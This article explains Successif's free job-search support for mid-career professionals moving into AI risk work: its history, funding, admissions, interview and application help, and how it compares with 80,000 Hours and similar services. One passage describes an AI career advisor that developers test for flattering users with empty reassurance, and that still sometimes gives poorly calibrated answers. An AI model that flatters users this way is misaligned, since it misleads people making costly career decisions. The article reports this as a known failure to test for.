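# Successif's job-search support for mid-career professionals moving into AI risk work

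## What Successif is and whom it helps

Successif is a non-profit that offers free, one-on-one career advice and job-search support to mid-career and senior professionals who want to move into AI risk work. Career advice helps people decide which problem, role or path to pursue, while job-search support helps them get a job once they have chosen a direction and includes feedback on application documents, interview practice and introductions to employers. AI risk work covers jobs meant to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, in technical safety, governance, policy, communications or operations. Successif calls this field "AI risk mitigation".

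Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, from July 2025, describes some advisees (people accepted into its advising programme) who kept their occupation, such as machine-learning engineer or product manager, and changed only the kind of organisation they worked for. Others left their occupation. Most of the public information about the service comes from Successif itself, and the rest comes largely from its funders, job listings and people who have used it.

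### From six causes to AI

Successif began advising in May 2022 under the name EA Pathfinder. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. In a June 2023 introduction on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Successif said it grew out of a belief that many experienced people shared the movement's values but worked on other things because they lacked information, held misconceptions or faced personal obstacles. Existing guidance, including that of the better-known career service 80,000 Hours, seemed to Successif to cater mostly to young people.

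At that point the organisation covered six areas: AI safety and governance, biological risk prevention, nuclear arms, climate change, animal welfare, and global health and development. ClaireB, who answers questions for Successif on the forum, gave figures for 102 former advisees, 43 of them women. On their application forms, which allowed more than one choice, 44 of the 102 had expressed an interest in global health and development, 38 in AI safety, 22 in animal welfare, 17 in biological risks, 11 in climate change and 2 in nuclear arms.

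Successif therefore turned towards AI more because it considered the work urgent than because most of its applicants had asked for it. Its stated reasons were that AI was advancing faster than expected, which left less time to reduce the risks, and that politicians had begun to take an interest. In October 2023 Successif opened a programme for people who already knew they wanted to work on catastrophic risks from AI, and reserved most of its one-on-one sessions for them. Applicants with other interests could still get peer support and group coaching. Successif said it might also refer them elsewhere, since other organisations had started to offer career services for mid-career people.

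The earlier programme included exercises in choosing between causes. Applicants to the AI programme have already chosen one, so advising sessions can focus on choosing a role and getting it.

By July 2025 the description no longer mentioned the other causes. *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with career advisors on the forum, introduced Successif as a service for experienced professionals interested in technical AI risk or in AI governance and policy. Successif has also added training for people already in the field. *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)* describes a free 17-week programme in which professionals in AI safety and policy learn to turn research into legislation, regulation or advocacy.

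In August 2026 Successif widened its scope again and advertised for a full-time biosecurity advisor. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Advisor, Biosecurity* lists the duties as advising mid-career and senior professionals, tracking what biosecurity organisations need and introducing suitable candidates to them. The salary ranged from $90,000 in Berlin to $112,000 in expensive places such as London. A second listing with a September deadline, the board's *Biosecurity Advisor*, includes "practical job-search support" among the duties, so Successif apparently intends to use the same model in a second field. In November 2026 the board's *Career Advising* still presented Successif's main service as help for people moving into AI risk reduction.

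### Grants

Successif doesn't charge its advisees and depends on donors. Its largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy dates its first support to February 2023 and lists the amount as $778,570 across two grants. It revised that figure in March 2024, so some of the money may have come later. In 2024 it recommended a further $1,149,000 over two years, bringing its total for advising to about $1.93 million.

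The stated purpose of the grants narrowed between the two awards. The first pair of grants was for career advice to help experienced professionals "have a higher impact with their careers", with no mention of AI. The later grant was for an advising service that helps such people into roles "focused on mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence". Successif had already announced its AI programme by then, and had publicly asked for money for it in June 2023, so the new wording probably reflects a change Successif had made on its own. The funders' programme headings are a poorer guide to the grants' purpose because they differ for the same grants. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists the first pair under growing the effective altruism community, while Open Philanthropy lists it under reducing global catastrophic risks.

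Good Ventures' *Successif* (2025) records a third award, of $227,000 in June 2025, for RAISEimpact, a consulting programme in which Successif works with the leaders of AI safety organisations on management and organisational culture. The programme has little to do with job-seekers, so estimates of what the advising costs should exclude this award.

### Why mid-career people

Successif argued in October 2023 that mid-career professionals do not need years of study before they are ready for a job. This matters to its case because the field cannot wait for newcomers to finish degrees if dangerous AI systems may arrive soon. Successif also sees value in mid-career professionals' networks and their longer experience of managing and leading people. They can mentor less experienced colleagues, which Successif said the field lacked. Their background in another field may also suggest useful analogies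 for problems in AI.

All of this depends on skills carrying over from one field to another. Successif drew on the "aptitudes" approach of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who advised people to build on what they do best before aiming at a particular role in a particular cause. Successif gave the example of a project manager who is good at keeping people focused and could raise the output of an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It also described a slower route, in which someone who hopes to audit AI systems first takes an auditing job unconnected with catastrophic risk and later moves into AI auditing with a stronger record. This route is hard to reconcile with the argument from urgency, since a stepping-stone job can easily take as long as a degree.

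Employers may not see experience the same way. The blogger gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, argued that people with the right skills can still fail early in a hiring process because they lack "context", roughly a familiarity with the field and how people in it think. Context might take only months to acquire, so this does not refute the claim about years of study, but it does mean that a good record elsewhere is not enough. Mentoring has limits too, because a former executive can start teaching a young team project management in the first week but is not qualified to supervise technical safety research without having done some.

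Through its early advising, Successif identified several obstacles that hold mid-career professionals back from moving into AI risk work. Some fear a lower salary, having to move their family, or having less autonomy in a more junior post. Others lack contacts or credentials in the new field, or have not looked for work in so long that they no longer know how. Successif says the women it advised often applied for posts below their level of experience, so it began running women-only workshops. An advisor can help more easily with missing contacts or rusty interview technique than with a pay cut.

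### The hiring market

Competition for the jobs is heavy. In July 2025 Successif said that a single post drew hundreds of applicants, and sometimes more than a thousand, and told its readers to treat rejection as normal. It did not break the figure down by role or employer, and it has some reason to stress how hard the jobs are to get, since it helps people compete for them. Still, the lower part of the range matches the figures one job-seeker heard from employers who had turned him down in 2024: 130 applications for a chief of staff, 170 for an operations lead and 372 for an operations manager.

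The same man, an urban planning consultant in his late fifties, published a tally of his job search. In the first four months of 2025, he looked at 73 openings and applied for 27. Employers gave him 7 work tests, which are sample tasks, often timed and paid, for judging candidates. The tests took 27 hours and earned him $1,510. He also had 8 interviews with 5 organisations. In June 2025, after 50 rejections, he became operations director of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

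He took part in Successif's programme but also used three other career services, so his experience is better evidence about the job market than about any one of them. He was also better placed than many, because his family supported him and he could afford to work part-time while he looked for a job.

Experienced applicants now compete with a growing number of people with specialised training. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 overview of hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will still finish such programmes in 2026. Most of them have trained for research, so they will compete directly with a mid-career engineer who wants a research post but may hardly affect a candidate for head of operations.

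In September 2023, Successif reported that some participants who had interviewed at well-regarded organisations complained of unreasonable demands, poor communication and, in some cases, job offers withdrawn at the last minute. Some were reconsidering whether to keep looking. Successif acknowledged that it was relying on only a few accounts.

### How people get in

People apply for advising, and both the application and the programme are free. In 2023 Successif asked for at least five years of professional experience, along with competence, promise and some early understanding of existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. When a forum reader asked whether the five years had to form a recognisable career, ClaireB replied that the work could be varied, but that years spent on a PhD generally did not count. Successif made exceptions and considered each profile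 as a whole, including signs of motivation, initiative and flexibility. Many participants had more than ten years of experience.

By early 2026 the process had become more formal. Successif's *Application Scorer*, an advert for a part-time contractor at $30 an hour, describes it. The scorer marks each application against a weighted rubric, which usually means giving a mark for each quality, multiplying it by that quality's weight and adding up the results. The scorer also writes short notes on unusual cases and on "dealbreakers", which presumably rule a person out whatever the total, and discusses borderline applicants with the team. Finally, the scorer recommends an advising track for each candidate.

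Successif wanted the scorer it hired to be fast and consistent. Consistency here means inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different scorers give the same application the same mark. Consistency is hard to combine with another requirement, that the scorer "read between the lines" and judge potential as well as credentials, because sensible people can disagree about potential. The scorer did not need to be an expert, and a course in AI safety or some reading was enough. Shortlisted candidates for the post had to pass a work test. Successif expected the scoring to take two or three hours a week, enough for perhaps a dozen or two applications but not for hundreds.

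Successif has not published the rubric, its weights or an acceptance rate. In a comment under gergo's post, Successif said it had expanded its capacity and was admitting a high proportion of applicants. If that is still true, getting into the programme is far easier than getting the jobs it prepares people for.

The advert also doesn't name the advising tracks. At *Inside Successif*, a joint online session, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, offered separate rooms for technical AI and AI policy, each with advisors, and the tracks may be divided the same way. They may instead be divided by seniority, since the EA Forum's *Successif* page mentioned a "concierge" service for senior professionals in October 2024.

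## How the application, interview and mentoring support works

### The role database

Successif does its own research into which jobs would do most to reduce the risks of AI. In October 2023 Successif described an internal database of these roles. Each entry lists the job's tasks, the required skills and background, the organisations where such a person would be especially useful, the questions employers often ask when hiring, and a way to judge whether a candidate fits. Staff gather the information by reading organisations' strategy documents, interviewing people in the field and following legal, political and technical developments. For each role they also work out a "theory of change", an explanation of how the work would reduce risk.

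An advisee could use the skills list in an entry like this to see which skills they lack, the list of organisations to find places to apply, and the questions for practice.

Successif published only part of the database because it did not want to help people get the same jobs if they had no interest in doing good. Candidates can memorise good answers to common interview questions, which makes those questions less useful to employers trying to find out whether a candidate cares about the risks. But withholding the material also keeps it from other career services and from well-motivated people who never apply to Successif. This matters less if Successif still admits a high proportion of its applicants, as it said it did in 2025. Its July 2025 account of the advising programme does not mention the database, so it is unclear whether staff still update it.

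### Application review

Advisees get feedback on their application materials, but Successif has not published how its advisors review them, how many drafts they will read or how quickly they reply. An advisee would normally bring a draft CV, cover letter or set of answers, get the advisor's comments and revise the draft before applying. In 2023 Successif said it also supported participants who applied to other organisations' training programmes, such as those of Horizon, which prepares people for AI policy work in the United States.

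The hard part of changing fields is describing old experience so that a new employer can see its use. Simon, a Successif advisor who answered readers' questions on the EA Forum in July 2025, asked one reader what they had most enjoyed in their studies or past jobs, how the underlying skills might carry over, and how technical they wanted their work to be. That reader was at the start of a career, but the questions suit an experienced person at least as well, because a job title like "school principal" gives little indication of which parts of the job a person did well.

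In *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background*, Moneer (2025), a former school principal, describes his year-long move from education into AI safety. Successif advised him during that year, and he now works there as an advisor. His CV had no AI governance jobs on it, so he added an entry for the career change itself. The entry listed the courses he had finished and gave the number of conversations he had held with people in the field, events he had attended and unpaid projects he had done. It also linked to a document about the projects, which at first described only one.

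The projects used skills from his earlier jobs. He had worked in evaluation, so he reviewed two organisations' theories of change. He had managed teachers, so he offered weekly leadership sessions to the director of an AI safety organisation and later joined its advisory board. This gave him management experience in the field to describe to employers. The new work improved his CV much more than the changes in wording did, which suggests that an advisor who sees only the draft can give limited help. Moneer does not say how much of the CV was his advisor's idea.

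How much familiarity with the field an applicant needs to show depends on the job. gergo expects this "context" to matter most in management, strategy research, fundraising and work on building up the field. He expects it to matter less in operations, communications, information security and the more experimental kinds of technical research. An advisor reviewing an application for a security job can therefore concentrate on the applicant's technical record, while someone applying to be head of strategy also has to show that they understand the arguments about AI risk.

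David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, told gergo in a reply that he did not mind whether candidates knew the in-group words, people or events. He wanted them to understand the basic ideas and to have thought seriously about AI risk and how soon it might arrive. He added that he might be in a minority among hiring managers. If most hiring managers share his view, adding terms like "takeoff speed" to a cover letter during an application review will do little to help the candidate.

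### Mock interviews

Successif has offered mock interviews since at least 2023. The questions in the role database would be an obvious source for these interviews, though Successif has not said that its advisors use them.

Interview practice is likely to help most with questions that experienced candidates would not face elsewhere. According to gergo, hiring managers ask themselves whether a candidate understands the implications of very powerful AI, how the candidate weighs catastrophic risks against present-day problems, and how much they would have to argue with the candidate about strategy. A manager from industry may have polished answers about leading teams but none on these topics. gergo also warns candidates not to pretend to be more or less worried about AI than they are, since they would not do well in an organisation where they had to keep pretending. A good mock interview would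 therefore help candidates explain their own views and find the gaps in them, without supplying approved answers.

Advisors also give feedback, which employers often don't. One senior professional described an interviewer who turned him down, explained which skills he was missing and arranged a second call to suggest other roles and contacts. gergo replied that this happens only in a minority of cases and that people rejected early typically get an email saying the employer cannot give individual feedback. He advised candidates to ask for feedback before the interview ends. An advisor's comments can partly replace the employer's, but their standards may differ, and an advisee may work hard to correct something the employer didn't mind.

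Confidence is also a problem. In June 2023, Successif said that women it advised often played down their accomplishments in interviews. Its preliminary evaluation of a women-only workshop indicated that participants got better at describing their achievements to employers. This is weak evidence that practice changes how people perform in real interviews, because Successif published no figures and a workshop differs from a mock interview.

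Hiring rounds in the field can include several interviews, timed work tests and trials lasting a day or even a week, according to gergo, who heard of one organisation that flew its top two candidates to its office for a week. Successif does not list practice for work tests or trials among its services, though an advisor might help with them informally.

### Mentoring

Successif's mentors were probably its own advisors under an earlier name. In June 2023, Successif said it matched advisees with "one of our mentors" according to their needs and background, and that the mentor then held one-on-one calls with them throughout the career change. Four months later, it listed "individual career mentorship sessions" as part of the AI programme. By July 2025, it was describing much the same work as an "advisor's". Successif has used "mentor" more loosely than is usual in mentor matching, which pairs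 someone with an experienced person who gives continuing guidance and often already does the kind of work they want to do. No public source shows that Successif also pairs advisees with mentors from outside the organisation.

These sessions mixed information with coaching. A mentor might explain how an engineer from another discipline could help make AI systems safe, help someone choose between options, or work on fears that held them back. Successif said it spent much of its advising time "giving permission", meaning it encouraged people to do something they already wanted to do, such as leaving a corporate job, turning down an offer others were pressing them to accept, or writing to someone they admired. The idea came from transactional analysis, a branch of psychology concerned with the instructions people absorb in childhood and still obey as adults.

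Successif describes advising as a continuing relationship that can last for weeks or months. By July 2025 it had held more than 400 sessions with more than 200 people, or about two each on average, so a long series of calls may not be typical. The average includes people who had just started, and some people may have had many more than two sessions. Successif has also said that advisors usually have several calls with an advisee and exchange emails, which may not count as sessions.

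Other programmes in the field offer mentoring in the usual sense. *Sci steps invites mentee applications* announced a free online scheme of six meetings with a mentor between February and April 2026. The benefits it listed included a mentor's larger professional network and the chance that the mentor would become a "senior friend". A Successif advisor can offer contacts and encouragement too, but may never have done the job an advisee wants, and so may know less about the day-to-day work.

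Advisees can also find mentors outside a programme. In *From rave websites to AI risk*, Gruban (2025), then Successif's chief operating officer, counts among his mentors a chief executive his first company hired, a friend he shared an office with, and a client. He never had formal mentoring meetings with them, but he made a point of spending time with them and noticed how and why they did things. An advisee without an outside mentor could look for one in the same way, perhaps by volunteering on a project with someone more experienced.

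### Opportunity matching

Successif connects advisees with jobs, projects and training programmes, a service it calls opportunity matching. The advisee provides a profile and a career direction, and Successif may suggest an opening or make an introduction. It has not explained how it chooses which advisees to put forward.

In 2023 Successif also offered its service to organisations working on AI. It invited them to bring it projects they had never hired for because the work needed unusual skills, and offered to find someone suitable. It also offered to headhunt for hard-to-fill roles and to pass on research ideas to its trainees as possible final projects. A small project of this kind lets an employer try someone out before committing to a full-time post, and gives the advisee relevant work to show other employers.

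Introductions matter because many jobs never reach a job board. gergo guessed that employers in the movement fill 30–50% of paid roles without an open hiring round. They may instead ask their contacts for a few names, hire a volunteer or give more work to someone who did well on a short contract. Some people create their own jobs by raising money for a project. Conor Barnes, replying to the post, estimated that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public advert, compared with about 20% of junior ones. These are informed guesses, and nobody in the exchange offered data. If they are roughly right, introductions are worth more to Successif's mid-career advisees than to recent graduates.

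gergo gives two main reasons for the practice. Open rounds take a great deal of staff time, and the field is small enough for employers to think they already know most of the eligible people. He also thinks the community relies too much on personal connections and expects open hiring to become more common as it grows. Opportunity matching helps an outsider get around this problem, but it does so by giving that person a connection, so an equally good candidate without one is still at a disadvantage.

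Practical constraints can rule out an otherwise good match. In a reply to gergo (2026), *Knowing when to invest in people, and how much (BC #17)*, a Successif advisor described a recent wave of senior operations jobs in places such as San Francisco and London for which they could recommend fewer than 10% of their strongest advisees, because the rest would not relocate. Visas can also be an obstacle, as can money, since someone who needs an income within three months cannot search as patiently as someone with a year's savings.

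Working for both sides may also create a conflict, because an employer wants the best candidate and each advisee wants to be recommended. If Successif recommended everyone, employers would soon ignore its recommendations. It presumably has to be selective, so some advisees will get much less from this part of the service than others.

Moneer was referred to his present job by his Successif advisor, Simon Haberfellner. The two had co-hosted a meeting at a conference in Berlin in September 2024, before Haberfellner became his advisor. The referral was unusual because the job, which Moneer took in July 2025, was at Successif itself. The case shows how an advisor who knows someone well can help them get hired, but not how often Successif's introductions persuade other employers.

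### Networking, study and support between sessions

Successif encourages advisees to build their own contacts as well. It presents networking as a matter of curiosity and shared interests, partly because many professionals dislike selling themselves. Successif says networking is far more effective than applying for twenty jobs that each attract hundreds of applicants. One advisee spoke to about 100 people before finding a suitable role, and those conversations led to a referral. Others succeeded after only a few conversations.

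Chapman, the urban planner who became operations director of MATS, took a similar approach. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* reports that by the end of 2024 he had met about 140 people and sent 21 job applications. Together with courses and conferences, this took him about 740 hours. Both stories come from people who found jobs, and nobody has counted those who held 100 conversations and found nothing. The advice still makes sense if so many senior jobs go unadvertised, but networking takes a lot of time and may not lead to a job.

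Volunteering can serve the same purpose. Another advisee approached four organisations that hadn't advertised for volunteers and made each a specific offer of help with leadership and evaluation. The commitments ranged from a single two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months. Eventually an AI risk organisation invited the advisee to join its advisory board. Successif recommends other ways to build a record, such as publishing articles, repeating the experiments in a research paper or taking on freelance work.

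Successif also warns people against studying for too long. Courses feel safer than applications because they carry no risk of rejection, and Successif describes excessive study as a form of "productive procrastination". Its advisors try to identify the skills an advisee needs for a particular role and skip the rest. Tom Rowlands, who worked for Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself, cautioned in a reply to gergo that some senior jobs need knowledge that takes much longer to acquire than the basic concepts. For example, a former investor who wants to award grants in AI safety might need to understand the strengths and weaknesses of different theories of change and how the field's funding works, and several months of study may be worthwhile for that person.

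Moneer's log of his year gives one example of how to balance a job search. He recorded more than 170 actions. About 40% were applications and work tests, and the rest were split roughly equally between study, building relationships and small projects. He was on a self-funded career break, so someone with a full-time job might copy the proportions but probably not the pace. He also warned that people who succeed tend to give their own strategy too much credit.

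Between sessions, advisors set tasks and check on progress, and advisees can join a Discord chat group for people making the same career change. Advisors also help advisees prepare for conferences and cope with rejection. One advisee aimed to get five rejected applications and five unanswered LinkedIn messages each month, which let them treat rejections as a sign of effort.

Successif says it cannot guarantee a job. Its advisors may make introductions, but they don't write applications, build contacts or attend interviews on anyone's behalf. They aim to help people reach their own decisions without telling them what to do. They are not trained therapists, and Successif asks people who need deeper emotional support to see a professional. This limit may be hard to apply because the programme offers confidence coaching, and someone who has had dozens of rejections may not know whether they need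 encouragement or treatment.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show where each kind of help might make a difference. Suppose 20% of a person's applications pass the first screening, 40% of those pass the work test, and 25% of the resulting interviews lead to an offer. Each application then has a 2% chance of leading to an offer (0.20 × 0.40 × 0.25).

If the person sends 30 applications, each with an independent 2% chance of an offer, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one offer is about 45%. If mock interviews raised the success rate at interview from 25% to 35%, each application would have a 2.8% chance, and the chance of at least one offer from 30 applications would be about 57%.

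| Invented scenario, 30 applications | Pass screening | Pass work test | Offer after interview | At least one offer | Expected work tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20% | 40% | 25% | 45% | 6 |
| Better interviews | 20% | 40% | 35% | 57% | 6 |
| Better documents | 28% | 40% | 25% | 57% | 8.4 |
| Introductions for 5 of the 30 | 20% for 25, 100% for 5 | 40% | 25% | 64% | 10 |

Application review mainly affects screening. Because the three rates multiply, raising the screening rate from 20% to 28% increases the chance of an offer as much as the improvement in interviews does. But it takes more of the applicant's time, because more applications lead to work tests.

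An introduction can help more if it lets someone skip screening. In the example, each introduced application has a 10% chance of an offer, five times the 2% chance of an ordinary one. Employers may still screen people whom a contact has recommended, so the last row shows the best case for introductions. Check-ins might help by keeping someone applying. Ten more applications at the original 2% would raise the chance of an offer from 45% to about 55%, nearly as much as the better interviews would. None of the services Successif lists directly targets the work test, the middle stage.

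These figures are too optimistic because they assume that each application's outcome is independent of the others. In fact, the same person sends every application, with the same work history and perhaps the same weakness, to employers who look for similar things. Suppose that half of all applicants have a 4% chance each time and the other half have no chance because of a problem they don't know about. The average chance is still 2%, but after 30 applications only about 35% of all applicants will have an offer. Sending more applications won't help the second group, who need someone to find the problem.

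In *Struggling to Transition into an EA-Aligned Job*, an experienced operations executive describes sending dozens of applications, probably more than 100, and getting three interviews and no offers. At the invented rates, 100 independent applications would yield about eight interviews and an 87% chance of at least one offer. The executive asked for feedback and heard that nothing was wrong with the CV or the interviews.

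## How it compares with 80,000 Hours and similar services

### Advising at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours gives free career advice to people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. In early 2025, it shifted its main effort to AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Its advisors still discuss biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas, but much of its work now overlaps with Successif's.

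Applicants to 80,000 Hours start with a form that takes about ten minutes, according to its *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*. A couple of paragraphs on their current thinking are enough, and they don't need a career plan or a chosen problem. An automated system makes the first assessment, using criteria that 80,000 Hours developed from more than 20,000 applications its staff reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. If 80,000 Hours is highly confident that staff would agree with the system, the decision can stand without anyone reading the application. Staff check these decisions from time to time, and applicants can ask for a second review. Most people get an answer within about two weeks.

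Successful applicants for 80,000 Hours advising choose an advisor and have a video call. The advisor reviews their options, suggests next steps and may introduce them to experts or hiring managers. Some advisors stay in touch afterwards, but 80,000 Hours often speaks to people only once. It is most interested in a second call when something has changed, for example when someone has finished a course or narrowed a long list of options to two or three.

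80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 advert for up to three more advisors, describes the calls in more detail. The advisor tries to identify the person's comparative advantage, checks whether they have a realistic idea of the problem they want to work on, and decides which introduction or objection is most likely to change what they do next. Advisors hold 10 to 12 of these calls a week. Within a year they should know two or three specialist areas well enough to challenge senior people who work in them. The duties do not include reviewing CVs or rehearsing interviews, though an advisor might do either informally.

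Applications to 80,000 Hours have grown much faster than the number of calls it holds. In 2020 it received 909 applications and held 284 calls, or about one call for every three applications. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven. These ratios are only a rough guide to the chance of acceptance, because some people have more than one call and advisors also approach promising people themselves. 80,000 Hours has raised its bar for applicants and describes staffing as the main limit on growth. At the end of 2025 it had four advisors and planned roughly 300 calls for the next quarter, according to its *Half-year update*. That is just under six a week for each advisor, about half the number in the later advert, so the advert may describe a full working week with no holidays or other projects.

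### The AI advisor

80,000 Hours also has an AI advisor that people can use without applying. By July 2026, its *Personalised career advice* advised newcomers to start there and apply for a human advisor when they wanted to go deeper. According to *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* by Addison, Luca and Cheng (2026), the AI advisor runs on Claude Fable, a model made by Anthropic. It searches for jobs, gives advice on CVs that users upload, remembers what users tell it and emails them about deadlines.

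Because chatbots can be too encouraging, the developers test whether the advisor offers empty reassurance when a user correctly suspects that a job is too much of a stretch. Addison has still seen it give poorly calibrated answers and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

A reader commenting on 80,000 Hours' *AI Uplift for Careers* asked whether the AI advisor could also help decide who gets time with a human. Several conversations with the advisor might reveal more about a person than a short form can, which could improve the selection. But people might be less open about their doubts if they knew the conversations counted towards an application.

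### Help without coaching

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which published 5,498 vacancies in 2024. Conor Barnes, who works on it, recommends it to people who expect AI to transform society within a few years, and says other boards offer more variety to people who are unsure about that. A board helps people find openings but does little to set them apart from other applicants. 80,000 Hours reported in late 2025 that the board was sending employers more low-quality candidates than in 2024.

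80,000 Hours' headhunting starts when a hiring manager describes a role. An AI system then searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and a human headhunter refines the list and sends it to the employer. A person in the database may therefore hear from an employer about a job they never applied for. De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026. As of its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours did not try to promote the jobs to candidates or help assess them.

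In *Talent Database Lead*, an advert for someone to improve its database, 80,000 Hours estimates that a search has a one-in-six chance of listing the person who gets the job. About half of the people hired were never in the database, which implies that a search finds the eventual hire about a third of the time when they are in it. More detailed profiles could raise that share, so a job-seeker has some reason to add more than a CV.

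A search used to take staff at 80,000 Hours two to five hours. In 2025 the organisation cut this to as little as five minutes, but by the end of the year it was putting more effort into searches run by people with AI assistance, because it had concluded that a few excellent searches for leading organisations were worth more than many good ones.

### The two services side by side

| | Successif | 80,000 Hours' human advising |
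|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing a role in AI risk work and getting it | Choosing a problem and career path, and planning next steps |
| Eligibility | Experienced professionals; at least five years' work as of 2023 | Any career stage, with social impact as a main goal |
| Length of contact | Weeks or months; about two sessions on average | Usually one call, with follow-up in some cases |
| Document feedback | Yes | Not listed, but the separate AI advisor accepts CVs |
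| Mock interviews | Yes | Not listed |
| Introductions | Yes | Yes, with headhunting as a separate service |
| Dependence on staff time | High throughout | High for calls, lower for screening |

The difference in contact may be smaller than it appears from the two descriptions, since Successif averages only about one session more than the usual single call at 80,000 Hours. Repeated sessions take staff time, and Successif works on a much smaller scale. In 2024 alone, 80,000 Hours held more than three times as many calls as Successif had reported in total by July 2025.

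Successif's original complaint that 80,000 Hours catered mostly to young people is less convincing now. 80,000 Hours says it advises mid- and late-career people and that employers often ask it for candidates with significant experience. But its 2026 advert for advisors lists reaching more senior audiences among the new approaches it wants to try, so it probably still thinks it could serve them better.

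### Other services for people changing careers

High Impact Professionals works mainly through groups. Its free six-week course is for mid-career and senior people who do not yet work at what it calls a high-impact organisation, and the current round ends on December 6, 2026. Its *Applications open for the Impact Accelerator Program* lists two to three hours of individual work a week, plus group sessions of an hour and a half. Members present their plans and obstacles for the others to discuss. They also have one-on-one sessions with each other and with facilitators, and a group that wants help with job-search strategy may get an extra session on it. Graduates get a mark on their profile in a directory that employers use to find candidates.

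A reader of Successif's 2023 introduction asked how it differed from High Impact Professionals, which replied that its own course had "decent overlap" with Successif's programmes, especially in peer support and overcoming personal barriers. It said the main difference was Successif's focus on AI and other long-term risks, since its own course favours no particular cause. The course suits an experienced person who has not settled on AI and would benefit from a group and a fixed timetable.

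Probably Good advises people at every career stage and across a range of causes, whether they want comments on a plan or are only beginning to explore. *Why you should apply for career advising* describes a useful call that took less than an hour. Probably Good's *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the service had roughly doubled its advising capacity since relaunching earlier that year, and was also developing group workshops. Probably Good is a better choice than Successif for a recent graduate, or for someone still deciding between AI and global health. When a reader asked how to choose between its advising and 80,000 Hours', Probably Good said to apply to both.

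Consultants for Impact selects people by their current profession. According to its profile on Idealist, a non-profit jobs site, it supports more than 1,500 consultants with career advice, referrals and retreats. Its advisors can assume a good deal about a client's strengths, which should make it easier to explain the client's experience to a new employer. A management consultant who is open to several causes could start there and go to Successif after choosing AI.

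Mentoring schemes offer another kind of continuing contact. The volunteer groups AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS ran a pilot, Mentorship in AGI Safety, in which each pair met about six times over three months. The organisers then took on new jobs and large projects and could not repeat it in the same form, so they merged it into the broader Sci.STEPS programme for young scientists. Two of the mentors in the early 2026 season focused on AI safety.

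*Sci steps invites mentee applications* explains that those mentors could comment on a CV or motivation letter from their own experience of applying. Six meetings is about three times Successif's average number of sessions. But the scheme is for people early in their careers, and it usually has more mentees than mentors. It would suit a doctoral student who wants to move into AI safety better than it would suit a former head of operations.

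### Is job-search support a distinct practice?

Successif can help with parts of a job search that come after a typical 80,000 Hours call. For example, its advisors can hold a mock interview, hear how the real one went, and start the next practice session with what the candidate struggled to explain, such as why they were leaving their industry. An advisor who speaks to someone only once can warn them about that problem but cannot check whether they have fixed it.

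But Successif also gives a lot of strategic advice to help people choose a direction. Its *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation* offers guidance on career paths that takes account of an advisee's family, finances and living situation. Its 2023 programme had skills assessments and a workshop on ikigai, a Japanese idea that Successif used to look for work that people love, are good at and can earn money from, and that the world needs.

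Successif's staff often give public advice that is hard to distinguish from a general career advisor's. Two of their answers in the *AMA* could have come from an 80,000 Hours advisor. Moneer suggested several kinds of technical work to an introverted software engineer and encouraged small, inexpensive experiments. Simon asked a philosophy graduate whether a for-profit job was really the most direct route into AI governance, and pointed them to the 80,000 Hours job board.

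80,000 Hours helps people look for jobs as well as choose a direction. In May 2026 it described the aim of its advisors, headhunters and job board as helping more people get high-impact roles. It also publishes advice for applicants, including *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*. Introductions are also common across these services. *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from*, a guide for employers, includes candidate records held by Successif, Probably Good, High Impact Professionals and Consultants for Impact.

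Ordinary career centres have also long offered CV help and mock interviews. Harvard career services' *AI for Interviews and Offers* advises candidates to book an advisor appointment or a mock interview, and recommends software for practising alone. Successif uses similar methods, but has the advantage of knowing AI risk employers. Its advantage over 80,000 Hours is that it openly offers practice and continuing support as part of advising. This combination is unusual among the services compared here, but another organisation could copy it by hiring advisors with similar knowledge and giving them enough time.

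AI tools may also make some of this support easier to replace. An applicant can already ask a chatbot to criticise a cover letter or invent interview questions as many times as they like. An advisor whose judgement an employer trusts can vouch for an applicant more effectively than a chatbot can. If applicants rely on AI for routine practice, Successif's advisors could spend more time on introductions and on problems applicants haven't noticed.

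In a testimonial on the 80,000 Hours advising page, Jessica Almy, policy director at the Good Food Institute, raises a different objection, that CV help is not what people need most. Almy writes that university career counsellors tend to focus on job listings, networking and "tweaking a resume", but that the larger questions explored with 80,000 Hours mattered far more in planning the next 30 years of a career. This is a serious objection because a polished application can get someone into the wrong job, and a mid-career professional may give up a good salary to take it.

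Successif would probably reply that its advisees have already answered part of the larger question by choosing AI risk and now need help getting hired. It could add that a 30-year plan is of limited use if the most important decisions about AI will come much sooner, and that its advisors also discuss direction. Almy's testimonial, which 80,000 Hours chose for its own page, shows what helped one person. On the same page, Zac Kenton, a research scientist at DeepMind, gives introductions much of the credit for an internship, so even satisfied users differ on what helped most.

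### Choosing between them

The best choice depends on what kind of help a person needs. Someone with ten years in finance who cannot decide between AI, pandemics and animal welfare should talk to 80,000 Hours or Probably Good before practising for interviews. 80,000 Hours says an early call may be more useful than one after the plan is complete. 80,000 Hours also suits a senior specialist who knows what they want to do and needs one good introduction, if they can get a call.

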